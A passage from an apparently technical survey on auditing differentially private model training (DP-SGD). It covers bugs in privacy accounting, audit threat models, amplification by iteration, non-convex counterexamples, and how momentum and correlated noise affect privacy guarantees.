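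The cause was a wrong sensitivity. The code averaged the loss over a batch of 4,096 records, which divided each record's error signal by 4,096 before clipping, so one record could still change the batch gradient by C₁C₂. The code then divided the sensitivity by 4,096 as well and added 4,096 times too little noise. The RDP privacy loss of a Gaussian step grows with the square of that factor, so the corrected accounting would give a loss nearly 17 million times as large per step. The audit's 2.79 exposed the error but indicated little about its size.

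Tramèr and colleagues note that 1,000 models, or about eight hours on one graphics processor, would have been enough to reject the claim. They also suggest checking, without an attack, that a sum over B records, each contributing at most s, is no longer than Bs. The faulty code failed this check. If a query mixes in earlier outputs, a developer should first subtract the part that the transcript determines, since that part may legitimately be much longer than Bs.

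Nasr and colleagues planted other bugs in DP-SGD code with a claimed ε of 1.27. When the code clipped the average gradient instead of each record's gradient, their audit gave ε > 35. They also detected slightly weak noise, which raised the true ε to 1.57. Older audit methods missed that bug even when it raised the true ε to 2.17.

### Seeing every update and inserting gradients

*Evaluating Differentially Private Machine Learning in Practice* (Jayaraman and Evans, 2019) found a "huge gap" between the guaranteed limits and what known attacks could infer, which suggested a wide safety margin. Later audits gave the attacker more of the powers that the privacy proof allows. For example, *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Annamalai and De Cristofaro, 2024) kept the training steps hidden but chose the model's starting weights to make the canary stand out.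 The table compares audits of DP-SGD, all on CIFAR-10 except the one in the fourth row, which used a dataset built for the attack.

| Audit | Attacker sees | Attacker controls | Claimed ε | Measured lower bound |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Nasr and colleagues, 2021 | Finished model's outputs | Nothing (the canary is an ordinary record) | 4 | 0.31 |
| Nasr and colleagues, 2023 | Finished model's outputs | One training image | 8 | about 1.6 |
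| Annamalai and De Cristofaro | Finished model's outputs | One record and the starting weights | 10 | 4.96 |
| Nasr and colleagues, 2021 | Every update | Gradients and the whole dataset | 4 | 3.6 |
| Nasr and colleagues, 2023 | Every update | One gradient per step | 8 | 7.09 |

The 7.09 comes from a Bayesian estimate, and a conventional confidence interval gives 5.80. The 1.6 is hard to interpret because random batches also weaken the attack in that experiment.

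In the 2021 experiments, seeing the intermediate models helped the attacker little by itself. With shopping records and a claimed ε of 2, an attacker who saw every model but had to use one fixed canary established a lower bound on ε of 0.25. Changing the canary at each step raised this to 0.37. Inserting gradients directly helped more, because the attacker can put the full length C into a single coordinate that other records barely affect, which is the worst case in the privacy proof. A real image may produce a shorter gradient, or one that overlaps with the others. Even so, in 2023 Nasr and colleagues got nearly tight results for ε below 10, using specially designed images and one network architecture.

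In *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model*, Cebere, Bellet and Papernot (2024) studied an attacker who inserts gradients during training but sees only the finished model. The attacker chooses all the inserted gradients before training, puts each one into the same coordinate, and afterwards measures how far that coordinate has moved. When the attacker inserted a gradient at every step, the lower bound on ε matched the accounted ε for two image classifiers.

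A short calculation shows why. Suppose the other records hardly affect the chosen coordinate. Over T steps the insertions add up to TC, while the noise grows only to √T σC. Their ratio is

$$\mu=\frac{TC}{\sqrt T\,\sigma C}=\frac{\sqrt T}{\sigma},$$

the same as for an observer who sees all T releases. Hiding the steps gains nothing for a record that is used at every step in this way.

When Cebere and colleagues inserted a gradient only at every fifth or twenty-fifth step and lengthened training to keep the number of insertions the same, the attack did not reach the accounted ε. The noise from the steps in between also accumulates in the coordinate. By the same calculation, the attacker's μ falls to 1/√5 and 1/√25 of the accounted value, or 45% and 20%. The accounting does not count this extra noise as protection, because the canary might also have influenced the other records' later gradients.

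### How later noise hides early data

For convex losses, such as that of logistic regression, the privacy analysis can count noise added after an example is used. *Privacy Amplification by Iteration* (Feldman, Mironov and colleagues, 2018) showed that hiding the intermediate models can greatly strengthen the guarantee. This works because a short enough gradient step on a smooth convex loss never moves two models further apart.

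Suppose Alice's record enters one step and n − 1 further noisy steps follow. Choose units in which her gradient moves the model by at most C and each step adds noise of σC. Just before the noise, the models with and without her record are at most C apart. The proof closes this gap a little at a time:

1. Treat a part of the gap, of length C/n, as if it belonged to the first noise draw. This leaves a gap of C − C/n.
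2. Take the next gradient step. The gap cannot grow.
3. Treat another C/n as part of the next noise draw, and repeat.

After n draws the two models coincide. All the evidence about Alice is now in n small shifts of the noise, each 1/(nσ) standard deviations long, so

$$\mu\le\sqrt{n\cdot\frac{1}{n^2\sigma^2}}=\frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt n} .$$

With σ = 1 and n = 100, the bound is 0.1 instead of 1. The argument works only if the intermediate models stay hidden, because an observer who saw them would see the gap itself.

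Strongly convex losses curve upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount, so each step shrinks the gap. If it shrinks by 5% per step, the same argument gives μ ≈ 0.002 after 100 draws. *Privacy Amplification by Mixing and Diffusion Mechanisms* (2019) proves this exponential improvement. Records in the last batch still get no benefit, but a developer can protect them by adding final steps on public data.

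A record used repeatedly needs a different argument. *Privacy of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2022) proves that for smooth convex losses on a bounded set of models, the total privacy loss stops growing after enough steps. The models from two runs can never be further apart than the width of the set, so enough later noise masks any earlier differences between them.

These proofs assume losses whose gradients are bounded without clipping. Per-example clipping can change the gradients so that a step moves two models farther apart, even on a convex loss, so the theorems do not automatically cover DP-SGD with clipping.

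### Non-convex losses

A small difference early in a neural network's training can change the course of the rest, and later gradients may amplify it. *It's Our Loss* (Annamalai, 2024) constructs a loss that systematically amplifies such differences in a model with one parameter. At each step, the loss reads the latest noisy result from the parameter's low digits, calculates how strongly it suggests that the canary is present, and adds this to a running total in the high digits. It then clears the low digits for the next step. The computation is spread across the gradients of ten billion other records, so each gradient is too small for clipping to affect it.

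Apart from rounding, the final parameter contains all the evidence from the transcript. In 10,000 simulated runs per test, the measured ε matched the accounted value at 1, 2, 4 and 10, although Annamalai did not compute confidence intervals for the error rates. Therefore, no theorem can guarantee that hiding the steps improves privacy for every loss function. The result does not show whether hiding them improves privacy for ordinary networks.

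Cebere and colleagues independently built a simpler example. The canary enters only the first step. After that, all other gradients push the model at full strength, in a direction that depends on which side of C/2 it is on. With large batches, this push outweighs the noise and preserves all the evidence from the first step. With batches that are small relative to the noise, the measured privacy loss fell over 25 steps and then levelled off above zero. This plateau is evidence that the privacy loss need not vanish over time, unlike in the convex case. The fall only suggests a privacy gain, since a better-designed loss function might preserve more of the evidence.

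Positive results exist for non-convex losses under further assumptions. *Privacy Loss of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent Might Converge* (2023) requires that training keep the model inside a bounded set or pull its parameters strongly towards zero. Noise then makes even the most distant models overlap a little after each step, so some information about the past is lost. But the overlap is less than one in a million if the set is ten noise standard deviations wide. Cebere and colleagues consider such assumptions unrealistic for large networks.

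*Differentially Private Neural Network Training Under the Hidden State Assumption* (2024) reports 82.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.64, for an observer who sees only the finished model. A membership attack on that model was right 50.5% of the time, which the paper presents as confirmation of the guarantee. But the same attack was right 59.0% of the time against a model trained without any privacy. Ignoring δ, ε = 0.64 allows attack accuracy of up to 65%, so by this measure the attack could not have refuted the claim even for the unprotected model.

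### What memory changes

Averaging the models is one of the simplest forms of memory, and it can undo the gain from hidden steps even in convex problems. *Private Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2020) proves this with a process that carries the model forward unchanged, apart from noise, for some steps and then resets it to zero before every new noise draw. The last model contains nothing about the early data, but the average still does. For example, let Alice's record shift the first of 1,000 models by C, and let the resets begin after the tenth. Her shift appears ten times in the sum of the models, so

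$$\mu=\frac{10}{\sigma\sqrt{(1^2+2^2+\dots+10^2)+990}}\approx\frac{0.27}{\sigma} .$$

The general bound for the last of 1,000 models is only 0.032/σ.

With momentum, the next step depends on both the model and the stored average, so a proof has to control the gap in both. Suppose two copies of a one-parameter model are 1 apart and their momenta are moving them apart by 1 per step. With a momentum decay of 0.9 and a convex loss that pulls back 10% of the gap, they are 1.8 apart after the next step. The argument for plain gradient steps therefore does not apply directly. Each noise draw also moves the model and the momentum together, so one draw cannot close separate gaps in both. This doesn't show that momentum leaks more, and a proof may still work with another way of measuring distance. The same caution applies to FO-DP-SGD and SMA-DP-SGD, whose updates depend on several earlier outputs.

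A guarantee for the finished model alone does not cover the optimizer's state, which developers often save with the model so that they can resume training. Suppose training runs for 1,000 steps with a momentum decay of 0.9, Alice's record enters only the last step, and the other gradients are fixed. The model alone then reveals μ ≈ 0.003/σ about her, but the saved momentum reveals 0.44/σ. Both are within the transcript's bound of 1/σ.

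Correlated noise also reduces the privacy gained by hiding the intermediate steps, because later draws cancel part of the noise that would have hidden early data, leaving less noise in the final model. In the earlier example of 1,000 steps, with each record used once and fixed gradients, the transcript guarantee is μ = 1/σ. For the final model alone, μ is 0.03/σ with independent noise, 0.18/σ when each step cancels 97% of the previous draw, and 0.30/σ when each step cancels parts of all earlier draws.

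No audit of private training with momentum, Adam or correlated noise appears to have been published. Modi and colleagues write that existing audits have almost entirely targeted DP-SGD. Cebere and colleagues trained without momentum.

The most efficient audits of DP-SGD may also be unsuitable for methods with memory. At each step, Nasr and colleagues compute the noisy sum with and without the inserted gradient, compare the two, and continue training from the version without it. They then combine the single-step results by composition, which reduces the number of training runs from thousands to two. In the earlier example of momentum on raw gradients, with β = 0.1 and σ = 1, such a test would measure only each gradient's immediate effect. It would give μ ≈ 1 after 100 steps, although the actual value is 9.29.

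To detect this error, an audit has to leave the canary in the training run and examine the outputs together. This normally takes many runs. Auditors can instead insert many canaries into a single run, but *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) notes that for some algorithms such audits do not seem to reach the true privacy loss, however much data they use. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) recommends looking inside the program, because testing only inputs and outputs is limited when an algorithm chains many different components.
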